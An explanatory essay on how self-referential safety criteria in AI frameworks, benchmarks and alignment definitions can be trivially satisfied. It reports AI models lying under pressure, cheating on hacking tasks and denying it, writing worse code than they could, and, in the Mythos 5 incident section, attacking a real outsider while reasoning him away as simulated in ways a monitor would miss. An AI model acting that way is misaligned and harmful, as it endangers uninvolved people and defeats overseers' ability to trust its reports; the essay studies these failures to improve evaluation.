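# How self-referential definitions make AI safety criteria trivially satisfiable

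## When a criterion depends on the thing it judges

A safety criterion is a rule for deciding whether an AI system passes or fails. Developers use such rules to decide whether to release a model, regulators to decide whether a developer has followed the law, and researchers to decide whether a training method has worked. The verdict depends on both the system and the standard, which is everything else used to reach the verdict, such as a danger threshold, a baseline for comparison, the wording of a rule, a judge, or a way of interpreting the evidence.

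A criterion is self-referential when the system it judges or that system's developer sets the standard, or when the standard varies with the system, unlike a speed limit, which does not depend on the car. Such criteria are common in AI safety, where a company may set the danger threshold for its own model, or write a rule and then decide what the rule means. Some self-referential criteria are useful. Others are trivially satisfiable, which means that every system they should sort passes them, whatever its safety. A regulator learns nothing from such a pass, yet on paper it looks the same as a pass on a test that a dangerous system would fail.

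Many of the most important criteria are in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards include classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, access controls and security measures. Frameworks also describe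 how the company tests its models, who oversees the process and how the company will revise the text, and nine of the twelve give conditions for halting a deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. In August 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), preliminary evidence that its then unreleased model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. SB 53, a California law that Anthropic endorsed, has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai.

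### The order of the quantifiers

Let C(x, s) mean that system x passes by standard s. With an ordinary criterion, evaluators fix s before examining any system and apply the same s to all of them. With a self-referential criterion, the standard is a function of the system, s = s(x), so the verdict is C(x, s(x)). The system being tested therefore helps determine the test.

Two claims about passing sound alike and differ a great deal:

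- There is a standard that every system passes. In symbols, ∃s ∀x C(x, s).
- For every system there is a standard that it passes. In symbols, ∀x ∃s C(x, s).

For example, if a school set an examination so easy that every pupil passed it, that would be a scandal, and anyone could expose it by reading the paper. But at nearly any school, each pupil can pass some examination, one in French, say, and another in swimming, and this is easy to arrange. If every pupil can pass the same examination, then each can pass some examination, but the converse does not hold.

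A self-referential standard can turn the weak claim that every system would pass some standard into an official pass for each system. Suppose this claim is true, and let C(x, y) mean that system x passes standard y. Then there is a rule f (logicians call it a Skolem function) that assigns each system a standard it passes, so C(x, f(x)) holds for every x. A developer who is allowed to choose the standard after seeing the system can use f to choose it. Each of the developer's systems will then pass, even if no published standard is one that every system would pass. An auditor who reads the published standard for one model will find a reasonable requirement that many other models would fail. To find the fault, the auditor has to ask how the developer chose that standard for that model.

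### Three kinds of triviality

Suppose a developer releases three systems in succession, Ash, Birch and Cedar, with risk scores of 20, 29 and 38. The model before Ash scored 12. Higher scores are worse, and the scale has no maximum. Suppose also that evidence from outside the developer shows that serious harm begins at 25, so Ash is safe but Birch and Cedar are not. A fixed limit of 25 correctly passes Ash and fails the other two. The table compares that limit with three self-referential ones.

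| System | Risk score | Fixed limit | Limit equal to the system's own score | Limit picked after testing | Limit ten points above the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 | 25: pass | 20: pass | 25: pass | 22: pass |
| Birch | 29 | 25: fail | 29: pass | 30: pass | 30: pass |
| Cedar | 38 | 25: fail | 38: pass | 40: pass | 39: pass |

A criterion is **trivial outright** when no possible system fails it. In symbols, C(x, s(x)) holds for all x. The simplest example is a rule that a system's score must not exceed a limit equal to that same score. Every score is less than or equal to itself, so even a system that scored 5,000 would pass. No developer would write the rule so openly, but "as safe as we can expect of this system" is equivalent if the system's own record is the only evidence of what to expect. Testing adds nothing, because everyone can know the verdict in advance.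 Even without self-reference, a fixed standard can be trivial outright if it is so lenient that no system could fail it.

A criterion is **trivial by choice** when the developer can pick a standard its system passes. For example, a policy might require a numerical limit but let the developer set it after the tests. Each limit in that column of the table is a real constraint, since Birch would have failed under Ash's limit of 25, and Cedar under Birch's limit of 30. Because the scale has no upper end, no limit is high enough for every possible system, so ∃s ∀x C(x, s) is false in this example while ∀x ∃s C(x, s) is true. The criterion is trivial only because the developer can choose a new limit for each system. A scrupulous developer could keep the limit at 25 and fail Birch. That verdict would be informative, but only to outsiders who already knew the developer was scrupulous, which is usually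 what is in doubt. Making the developer commit to a number before training removes much of this freedom, but not all of it, since a developer can often guess roughly how its next model will score.

A criterion is **trivial by drift** when its standard moves with the system, so that the change it should catch never causes a failure. In the last column, each release may score up to ten points more than the one before. The developer's models climb from 12 to 38, more than triple, and pass at every step. In general, if r(x) is the risk score and d the permitted increase, the rule r(xₜ) ≤ r(xₜ₋₁) + d lets the nth release score as much as r(x₀) + nd. With d at ten, ten passes can add a hundred points. A system can fail this rule, unlike the limit equal to its own score. A jump from 20 to 35 breaks it, so it works as an alarm for sudden jumps. But if its purpose was to stop a slow climb, it passes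 every system it should have caught.

An outsider needs different evidence to detect each of these cases. A careful reader can often recognise outright triviality from the criterion's wording alone. To recognise triviality by choice, the reader must know who set the standard and when. Drift doesn't show in any single verdict, so detecting it requires comparing verdicts across a series of releases.

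All three lack discriminating power, the ability to separate systems known to be unsafe from systems known to be safe. One simple measure is the share of safe systems that pass minus the share of unsafe systems that pass. For the fixed limit this is 1 − 0 = 1. For each of the self-referential limits it is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as tossing a coin would score on average. A criterion that failed every system would also score zero, so making a criterion stricter does not by itself solve the problem. The calculation needs labels that come from somewhere other than the criterion, so tests for triviality rely on known-bad systems, which researchers have built or chosen because they have the fault in question.

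### Why self-reference alone is not the fault

Many sound criteria have the form C(x, s(x)), so an auditor can't reject a criterion just because it has that form.

"No worse than last year" takes its standard from the developer's own earlier model. Ash fails it immediately, with 20 against 12. The rule also prevents scores from creeping up over time, because if no release scores worse than the one before it, none can score worse than the first. All the creep in the table came from the ten-point allowance. But if a test cannot distinguish scores less than ten points apart, a rule with no stated allowance works in practice like one with an allowance of ten. Comparing every release with the same early release, instead of the latest one, keeps these increases from accumulating. With a permanent baseline of 12 and a ten-point allowance, the limit stays at 22 and Birch fails.

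The ordinary test of honesty is whether a speaker says what it believes, so the standard depends on the speaker's own beliefs. Two speakers can make the same assertion and get different verdicts because they believe different things. Yet people can fail this test, and do every day, because a person's assertions and beliefs can change independently.

This suggests that a self-referential criterion can detect something only if what it judges can differ from the standard it sets. This year's score can differ from last year's, and a statement can differ from a belief, but comparing a score with itself will never show a difference. Relative thresholds can be met in practice. Anthropic's framework, for example, has a threshold for a doubling of the pace of AI progress relative to an earlier rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company judged in November 2026 that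 it had met this threshold.

A relative criterion supports only a relative conclusion. A speaker with many false beliefs can be perfectly honest. If a developer's last model was dangerous, its new model can be just as dangerous and still count as "no worse", so it is a mistake to read "no worse" as "safe".

### Two remarks by Wittgenstein

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains two remarks that fit different parts of this problem. In section 50, he considers the standard metre, the metal bar that then defined the unit of length, and says we can state neither that it is one metre long nor that it is not. Müller (2023) explains the reasoning in *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre*. If "x metres long" means "x times as long as that bar", then calling the bar one metre long amounts to saying "this is as long as this". In section 279, which Maguire and Maguire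 (2018) quote alongside section 50 in *On the Measurability of Measurement Standards*, a man insists that he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. Both examples are outright trivial, because the thing measured is also the measure and so the comparison cannot fail.

The philosopher Saul Kripke used the metre bar to draw a further distinction, between what can be known in advance and what could not have been otherwise. Whoever defines the metre by the bar knows without investigation that the bar is one metre long at that moment, but the bar might have had another length if someone had heated or strained it. Similarly, when a safety criterion depends on the system it judges, the developer can know before testing that the system will pass, even though the system might well have been dangerous.

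Philosophers disagree about how far the remark on the metre holds. Müller argues that Wittgenstein offers it only as an illustration and never affirms it, and that metrologists (the scientists who maintain units of measurement) never worked in the way it supposes. When they adopted a new prototype metre in 1889, they also made a few dozen bars of the same alloy, sent copies to different countries, and later compared the official copies with one another. They found that the official prototype had shrunk by half a micrometre. If the bar alone had been the standard, they could not have said that it had shrunk and would have had to say that everything else in the universe had grown.

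Maguire and Maguire come to a similar view by another route. They imagine a dictator who makes the length of his beard the unit of measurement, which causes bridges to fall down and ships to sink. People need a unit of length for building and predicting, so a standard has to be stable, and a more stable standard can always be used to measure the old one. This seems right, and it applies to AI safety criteria too. Metrologists discovered that the prototype had shrunk because they had kept other bars and were willing to count them as evidence against the official one. A developer that compares each model only with its own latest model has no other standard that could reveal such drift.

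The second remark, in section 258, is about judging. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* (2014) presents it through a man on a desert island who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. Only his own impression determines whether today's sensation is the same as last week's. Wittgenstein comments that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and that this only means we cannot talk about "right" at all. As the essay *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* explains, his reasoning is that a word has meaning only if some uses of it are correct and others incorrect. The diarist cannot use "S" incorrectly, so it has no meaning.

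The metre bar is the standard for its own measurement, while in the diary case the act of judging sets the standard. A developer that is the only interpreter of its own safety rule is in the diarist's position. So is a judge model, a language model that grades a language model's outputs, if nobody ever checks its grades against anything else. However sincere and careful such a judge is, it cannot be wrong by its own standard, so being right by that standard is no achievement. Adding another judge helps only if that judge is also checked against something, and any repair has to stop this regress somewhere.

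The comparison with Wittgenstein's diarist is limited, because the diarist records a sensation that nobody else could know even in principle. A company's reading of its own policy is private only because the company keeps it private, and outsiders could dispute that reading if they had the evidence. The developer's problem is therefore easier to fix than the diarist's.

### Vagueness, weak enforcement and Goodhart's law

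Critics make several complaints about safety frameworks, and circularity is easy to overlook among them. The complaints are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies.

Vagueness is the most familiar flaw in safety criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate in terms an outsider could verify, and the frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" in place of measurable conditions. A vague standard leaves borderline cases open, but a model can still clearly fail it. One that walked a novice through building a working pathogen would pose a "severe" risk on anybody's reading.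 A circular standard can be numerically exact, as the limits in the table are, and still be impossible to fail. A vague standard becomes just as trivial if the developer alone can decide afterwards what its words meant, because the developer can then choose a meaning that its model satisfies.

Enforcement is weak when a company can ignore the result of applying a criterion, even if the criterion sorts systems well. The Future of Life Institute complains that xAI's framework has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Stiffer penalties would address that problem, but they would not fix a trivially satisfiable criterion, because no system would ever fail it and incur a fine. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, so its deterrent effect is limited by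 what the developer chose to publish. Stelling and colleagues also note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

Goodhart's law is the hardest to separate from circularity. It holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Suppose Birch's developer trains the model on the test itself until it scores 24, but the model remains just as dangerous. Birch now passes the fixed limit of 25. The limit and the meaning of "safe" have not changed, but the score no longer tracks the risk, and anyone with an independent way of measuring the risk can show the discrepancy.

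In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) distinguishes Goodhart's law from what he calls the circularity problem. Goodhart's law, he argues, assumes a stable target that the measure fails to track. In the circularity problem, the target itself changes as researchers build systems to do well on a benchmark and the field gradually comes to define the capability as whatever the benchmark rewards. The measure and the target then no longer differ. In the notation of C(x, s), Goodhart's law covers cases where s is fixed and systems learn to satisfy it without being safe, whereas in circularity s moves towards the systems. Fresh or secret test questions help with the first problem but not the second, because they would embody the same shifted idea of what to test for.

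His worked example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines capable of "autonomous learning", meaning learning from interaction with the world without a training process run by people. They proposed testing for this by counting how many trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with a human, and how many hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's command of language. Kalaitzidis objects that both tests measure only the result. A system that reached the human figure by brute-force fitting to data would pass alongside one that learned as the proposal describes, and passing would then count as proof of the capability. He instead asks for "discriminative validity", which a benchmark lacks if a system without the target mechanism can pass it, or if it cannot single out a system that has the mechanism.

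This is close to discriminating power but more demanding, because the test must identify an inner mechanism as well as sort good outcomes from bad. Someone who cares only about results could fairly reply that a machine which learns as fast as a child has learned, however it did so. That reply is weaker for safety, since a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test gives the same results as a safe one until the test is over. Kalaitzidis's audit shows that the wrong kind of system could pass these tests, but it doesn't produce one that does. Its subject is capability benchmarks, where a standard can soften without anyone intending it, whereas in safety whoever sets the standard often has the most to gain from softening it.

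## Standards scaled to the system's own effort and ability

Under some criteria, a system passes if it does its best. Nobody has to write a separate standard, because what counts as passing depends on the system's own abilities, so a system with poor abilities can pass by doing little. Refusals are the simplest example because evaluators can count them.

### Refusing whatever looks harmful

Suppose a developer promises that its model will make its best effort to refuse harmful requests, meaning that it will refuse any request it recognises as harmful. Evaluators send the model 1,000 harmful requests. It recognises 300 as harmful, refuses 297 of those, and answers the other 703. The model scores 99% by the developer's standard, although it refused only 29.7% of the harmful requests.

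Let r be the share of harmful requests that the model recognises, and q the share of those that it refuses. If it refuses none of the others, it refuses r × q of all harmful requests. With r = 0.3 and q = 0.99, that is 0.297. The best-effort score is q alone, so a model that recognises nearly all harmful requests can get the same score as one that recognises almost none.

Worse recognition can even raise the score. Suppose that 100 of the 300 recognised requests were blatant and 200 were disguised, for instance as fiction or homework, and that the three the model failed to refuse were all disguised. If an update leaves the model able to recognise only the 100 blatant requests, and it refuses them all, it scores 100%. The table adds a third model that recognises far more requests but complies with them more often.

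| Model | Recognised | Refused | Score by its own recognition | Score by the requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 297 | 99% | 29.7% |
| After the update | 100 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Better at recognising harm | 900 | 810 | 90% | 81% |

The two scores rank the models in opposite orders. A model that recognised no request as harmful would have no score, because zero divided by zero is undefined, but it would still satisfy the rule "If the model recognises a request as harmful, it refuses." That rule is true of every request if its condition is never met. Engineers look for this fault by vacuity checking.

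The rule does catch models that knowingly help with harm. A model that recognised 300 harmful requests and answered half of them would score 50%. But the rule cannot detect poor recognition, and a developer could eliminate the three knowing failures by making the model worse at recognising harmful requests.

In their 2025 system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem by measuring refusals over prompts they had already classed as violating their policies. A model's failure to recognize a harmful prompt therefore counted against it. Because a model could score 100% by refusing everything, Anthropic also reported how often its models refused harmless requests. The results still depend on which prompts the developer picks.

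### The haystack defence

English judges considered the best-effort defence in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land. Hay heats up as it decomposes and can catch fire, and over five weeks people warned him several times that the stack was dangerous. He replied that "he would chance it". He had given the stack a chimney as a precaution, but it still caught fire and burned down two of Vaughan's cottages. The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had been bound to take the care a prudent man would have taken. Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, because he should not be blamed for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence.

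The Court of Common Pleas rejected the argument. Chief Justice Tindal objected that liability would then vary with each person's judgment, as much as the length of each person's foot, and that this would amount to no rule at all. The court kept the prudent man standard, which became the "reasonable person" standard of later negligence law.

Another reason to think the court was right is that the fire did the same damage to Vaughan's cottages whatever Menlove had believed about hay. When a criterion exists to protect other people, a rule that excuses the limits of the person or system being judged does nothing to reduce the danger those limits create. Menlove's rule would also have required less care from him the less he understood.

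The haystack's owner might have failed even the test he asked for, since he said he would chance it and so had presumably noticed the risk. The prudent-man rule made it unnecessary to settle this, because a jury can compare a haystack with ordinary farming practice without finding out what its owner was thinking. An external standard offers the same advantage to evaluators of AI systems, who have at least as much trouble finding out what a model recognised.

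The law makes some allowance for ability. Courts usually judge a child against a careful child of similar age. That standard depends on a class of people rather than the individual, so a careless child can still fail it.

### Separating will from skill

Researchers have nevertheless deliberately defined alignment in terms of a system's effort and ability. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, called a system aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". He had proposed this definition in 2018, using the analogy of a human assistant. An assistant who buys apples because they believe the boss likes them is aligned even if the boss prefers oranges. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

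A clumsy system that means well can satisfy a definition based on motives, and Christiano accepted this. In his account, an aligned system might overlook a bad side effect, or even build an unaligned system by mistake. He also saw that the definition stops applying at very low levels of ability. If an assistant cannot recognise its operator or communicate with them, it may make no sense to ask whether it is aligned. "Not applicable" is a much better result here than "pass", and the best-effort refusal rule would be less misleading if it also counted as "not applicable" for a model that recognises nothing.

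Some researchers objected that the definition treats urgent problems as mere matters of competence, such as helping people understand their own values or protecting them from manipulation by other AI systems. Christiano partly agreed. He still wanted a separate word for the problem of motives, but said he should not have suggested, when defining the word, that the excluded problems were less urgent. A self-relative criterion can be sound and still do damage if people assume that any system that meets it is safe overall.

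Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI gave the idea a more testable form in 2021, in an appendix to their paper on Codex, a model that writes computer code. Suppose a model outputs B when the user would prefer A. Under their definition, the model is misaligned if it is capable of outputting A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A program that printed random letters would meet neither condition, so it would never count as misaligned even though it would fail every user.

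The clause is meant to separate what a system tries to do from what it is able to do. Without it, every wrong answer would count as misalignment, and every gain in skill would look like a gain in alignment. The distinction let Chen and colleagues identify a fault in Codex that an ordinary coding test would have recorded as lack of skill. When a prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap was wider in larger models.

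The researchers could show that Codex was misaligned only because they had separate evidence of its ability, namely its better work on clean prompts. If evaluators judge a model's ability solely by its performance on the occasion in question, each failure counts as proof that the model could not have done better, and the criterion becomes trivial because no model is ever misaligned. A milder version of this problem arises if a model hides its abilities from evaluators, because the requirement that the model be capable of the task will then exclude some failures that should count as misalignment.

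An ability clause has the advantage of becoming stricter as the system improves, because it excuses fewer of a more capable model's failures. By contrast, a standard that allows each release to be ten points riskier than the last becomes looser. A weak model passes an ability clause easily, which may be tolerable if the model is too weak to do much damage, but not if it is in charge of a hospital's drug orders.

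The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a definition with no such clause. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". A model that tries to act as intended but does not do so reliably is not aligned under this definition. AISI's definition is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a system, but working out why a system failed requires the distinction that Chen and colleagues drew.

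### Honesty as agreement with the model's own beliefs

Honesty needs the same separation, because a speaker can be wrong without lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers for often treating tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, which makes a model seem more honest as it learns more facts. Under the benchmark's definition, a model lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. Accuracy is measured separately, by comparing the model's belief with the truth.

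This works only if researchers can determine B independently of S. Each of the 1,500 test items concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example while it drafts a press statement. Separately, the researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, or the model does not know, the researchers record "no belief". A judge model identifies the value each answer implies for the proposition, and a program compares the values. On a sample of 150 items, the results agreed with hand labelling 86.4% of the time.

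Models do fail this test. Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the items, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). An accuracy test would have missed the decline in honesty. The benchmark also detects changes in a model's willingness to be honest when its ability stays the same. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of a small model, Llama-2-7B, by 12.2% without teaching it any new facts about the propositions.

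The weak point is how the honesty score treats "no belief" items. Ren and colleagues reason that a model without a belief cannot contradict one, so they do not count these items as lies, and they treat evasive answers the same way. Because the score is 1 minus the share of lies, ignorance and evasion both raise it. The last three columns below are calculated from the lie and honesty rates in their results.

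| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Evaded, refused or had no belief | Honesty score | Honest share of items where the model either lied or was honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model whose beliefs were accurate on only 23.0% of the items, ranks first on the honesty score. It had the lowest rate of lying of any model tested, but also the lowest rate of explicit honesty. As with refusal, a system that knows less has fewer chances to fail. A model that answered every question at random would do even better, because it would seldom hold a stable belief to contradict.

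Unlike the best-effort rule, the benchmark includes data that expose the problem. Ren and colleagues publish the honest and dishonest shares separately. In an appendix, they also drop the items on which a model had no belief, which weakens the link between computing power and dishonesty but does not eliminate it. They also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. Llama 3.2 1B's rate of lying rose from 13.1% to 35.8%, so part of its good score came from having only one chance to lie.

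A more troubling case is a model that gives the same false answer under pressure and in neutral conditions, which counts as honest because S and B agree. The separate accuracy score would reveal some of these cases, because a capable model that was wrong about famous facts would look odd, but it would not help with facts the evaluators could not check. The benchmark therefore assumes that the neutral questions give the model no reason to lie. As a check, the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

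These results cover models released up to early 2025. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a newer test, AISI gave five leading models hacking tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The evaluators compared each answer with what the model had done, so a model did not pass automatically if it was unaware that it had cheated. However, a false denial is not necessarily a lie, since a model might not have classed its own conduct as cheating. Showing that it lied would require finding out what it believed, as the MASK benchmark tries to do.

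### An attack the model itself called harmful

An AISI exercise that went wrong in July 2026 tested this kind of excuse. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, to find out what models can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into the project of a software maintainer unconnected to the test. AISI reports that this caused no real-world harm.

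In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. Under a best-effort rule, that is a complete defence, because the model did not recognise its target as a real person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the defence holds.

They rebuilt the situation in a simulation without internet access, starting just before the harmful step. Models on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They varied the number of additions from none to 16. From each starting point, they let the model carry on with its task and, separately, asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise. This gave them both the model's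 conduct and its judgment based on the same information.

With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 samples.

In the refusal example, a model improved its score by recognising less. Järviniemi and colleagues did the reverse, raising a model's recognition step by step to see whether its behaviour would change to match. Their standard is as self-relative as the best-effort rule, because it consists of the model's own answers, but the model can no longer meet it through ignorance. The result also meets both conditions of the Codex paper's definition of misalignment. Mythos 5's answers showed that it could tell the attack was harmful,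 and it was able to hold back, as it did in most samples when the summary told it to.

The verdict depends heavily on what evaluators count as evidence that a model recognised the harm. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An evaluator who relied only on this reasoning would excuse many of the attacks as honest oversights, but the same attacks look far worse when the answers to the separate questions are considered.

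The failure to recognise the target was also biased. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and every one favoured the conclusion that he or she was simulated. Several were circular. Mythos 5 argued that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the person it was attacking must belong to the exercise. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents, in which its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. Citing Anthropic's analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues note that an automated monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of those incidents, because the model's reasoning made the behaviour sound legitimate. A monitor that accepts a model's account of its own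 actions is applying the best-effort rule, even if nobody chose that rule.

The experiment's separate questions show what a model can judge when asked, but the model may never have made that judgment while working on the task. The results also depended on which question was asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack from starting points where they separately answered that it would harm real people. But when the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it also reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test, so its restraint may not carry over to real work.

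A second experiment, with 100 varied scenarios, shows why counting attacks alone would not have been enough. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. However, those two models gave different reasons for stopping short. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mainly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models held back by practical obstacles might attack more often where attacking is easier.

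## Danger thresholds that move with the developer, its rivals or the public

Developers usually judge a system's danger by comparing it with something else, such as the tools of an earlier year, a skilled person, their own last model or a competitor's. This comparison point is the baseline. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to the baseline, and absolute risk is the total. Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack in a given year is 2%, and releasing a new model raises it to 3%. The model's marginal risk is one percentage point. If another company then releases an equally dangerous model that gives attackers no extra help, its marginal risk is zero, although the chance of an attack is still 3%.

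In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data for estimating their absolute probability, but evaluators can compare how much help two tools give. The brief lists four kinds of baseline, some of which move more easily than others.

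| Baseline | What moves it | Who can move it |
|---|---|---|
| The tools or models of a past year | Nothing, though records of that year may be lost | Only whoever rewrites the threshold |
| Human ability | Education, AI assistance, or testing different people | The public, and developers whose products people use |
| The developer's previous model | Every release | The developer |
| A rival's model | The rival's releases and changes to its safeguards | Rivals |

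Fixing the baseline at a particular date or an early release keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed a date for biology. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework compared the help a model gives to novices with the tools available in 2021. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

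### Research speed and the developer's own record

For AI research, the same Anthropic policy uses a baseline without a date. A model that speeds up the building of its successors could make progress keep accelerating, leaving people little time to check each new system. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

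This comparison uses Anthropic's own staff, whose work changes as models improve. Researchers who hand routine coding to a model spend more time on whatever the model does badly. A test of whether models can replace everyone then becomes a test of the hardest remaining work, so a company could rely on AI for nearly all its research even if its models fail the test. The acceleration condition partly covers this gap because it depends on the pace of progress, not on who does which work.

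Acceleration here means doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, so effective computing power rises to 3 × 3 = 9 times its previous level. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, which multiplies effective computing power by 9 × 9 = 81, not 2 × 9 = 18. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress, because progress does not rise in proportion to effort.

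The new rate must be double each of two baselines. The first is the fastest rate Anthropic has observed, over at least three generations of models, without significant AI contributions to the research. This baseline stops changing once AI contributes significantly to all new work. The second is the rate Anthropic would expect without those contributions, which the company has to estimate because nobody can observe it while AI is helping.

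The rate must be double both baselines, so the higher one sets the threshold. Doubling the rate squares the yearly factor. If the record shows ninefold progress a year and Anthropic also expects ninefold from its human researchers alone, the threshold is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If Anthropic comes to believe that those researchers would manage twelvefold, perhaps because it has hired more of them, the threshold rises to 12 × 12 = 144-fold, even though no model has changed. The threshold also depends on how Anthropic interprets "significant". If it decided that AI had played only a minor part in some unusually fast period, that period would join the human record and raise the threshold.

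Expectations can also make the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic only has to expect a doubled rate, not observe one, and to have a plausible case that automation is substantially responsible.

The July 2026 revision settled how to treat AI that only restores an earlier rate of progress. Suppose progress by human effort alone has slowed from ninefold a year to threefold, and AI brings it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. Anthropic does not count this as meeting the threshold. It reasons that a steady overall pace is grounds for expecting more of the same, and it wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. That aim is defensible, but AI already accounts for half the progress in this example, so someone more concerned with how far people still control the research would want a threshold there too.

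Five months earlier, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had used a baseline with fixed dates. It set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Researchers could argue about how fast AI advanced in those years, but no later estimate by the company could change which years counted. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Version 3.0 had removed a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had promised that once a model reached that level, it would make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

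OpenAI's 2025 framework defined its research thresholds relative to 2024. A model reached the "High" level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. One sign of the "Critical" level was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's forecasts could not raise either threshold. But the company could still decide what counted as a generation, and its 2024 working habits become harder to reconstruct as staff leave and tools change.

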